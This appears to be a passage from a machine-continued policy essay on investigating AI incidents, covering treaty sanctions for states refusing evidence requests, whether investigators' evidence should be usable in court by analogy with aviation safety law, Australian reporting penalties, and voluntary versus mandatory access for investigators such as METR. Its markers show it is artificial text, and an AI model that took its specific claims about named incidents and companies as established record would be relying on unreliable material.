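Publishing a refusal may achieve little on its own, as China's refusals of WHO's requests about COVID-19 have shown. A treaty could also penalize a refusing state without a court by suspending its right to request evidence for perhaps two years. Most states would lose the benefit that made the agreement worth signing, but a state with most of the leading developers would lose much less. If one of the most powerful states refuses, the realistic aim is to make the refusal public and to have enough evidence held by the cloud company and the victim to continue the investigation.

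### Whether evidence given to investigators should be usable in court

In the United States, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The international rules in Annex 13 similarly require states to reserve cockpit recordings and witness statements for the safety investigation. A state can release them for another purpose only if a designated authority decides the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The reasoning is that pilots who fear a lawsuit or prison will tell investigators as little as possible, so the same mistake may cause another fatal accident.

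Aviation offers some evidence for this view. US regulators waive penalties for most accidental rule violations if the person responsible reports them within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. The programme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody knows how many it would receive without the waiver.

Critics reply that such protection shields wrongdoing. Victims may lose the best proof of what happened to them, and a company could give investigators its most damaging files so that no court would see them. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted over the Medicare breach, and they would not have welcomed a rule that kept the company's transcripts out of court.

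The disagreement narrows if the rule separates statements from records. An engineer asked why nobody stopped a test can choose how much to say, so a promise of protection may produce a fuller answer. Transcripts and weights already exist, and a preservation duty requires the company to keep them however candid it wants to be. A fair rule would therefore protect interviews and the investigators' analysis, but leave existing records available to courts through the usual procedures. US aviation law makes a similar distinction, since litigants can still use the investigators' factual reports.

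Australia is considering another kind of protection, which would give companies some relief from penalties if they report in time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The length of the reporting period is still unclear. This would encourage early notice, but a company could qualify with a brief email, so the law should also require it to have frozen the relevant records by the time it reports.

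When access is voluntary, investigators have a reason to avoid harsh findings, which could discourage companies from inviting them. METR admitted that its worry about deterring other companies affected some of its judgements about drafting. If an investigator softens a report for this reason, readers can't tell by how much. The companies with most to hide are also the least likely to invite investigators, so voluntary access leads to investigations of the wrong cases.

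OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions, and that a legal framework would set "clear expectations". Their support for reporting does not necessarily mean they would accept inspection, since a company that reports an incident still decides what outsiders see.

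A binding duty could lead some companies to share less than they would voluntarily. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 unredacted transcripts without any law requiring it, whereas a company facing a legal minimum may supply only that and have its lawyers dispute any further request. But the minimum would also apply to developers that would never have given METR access voluntarily.
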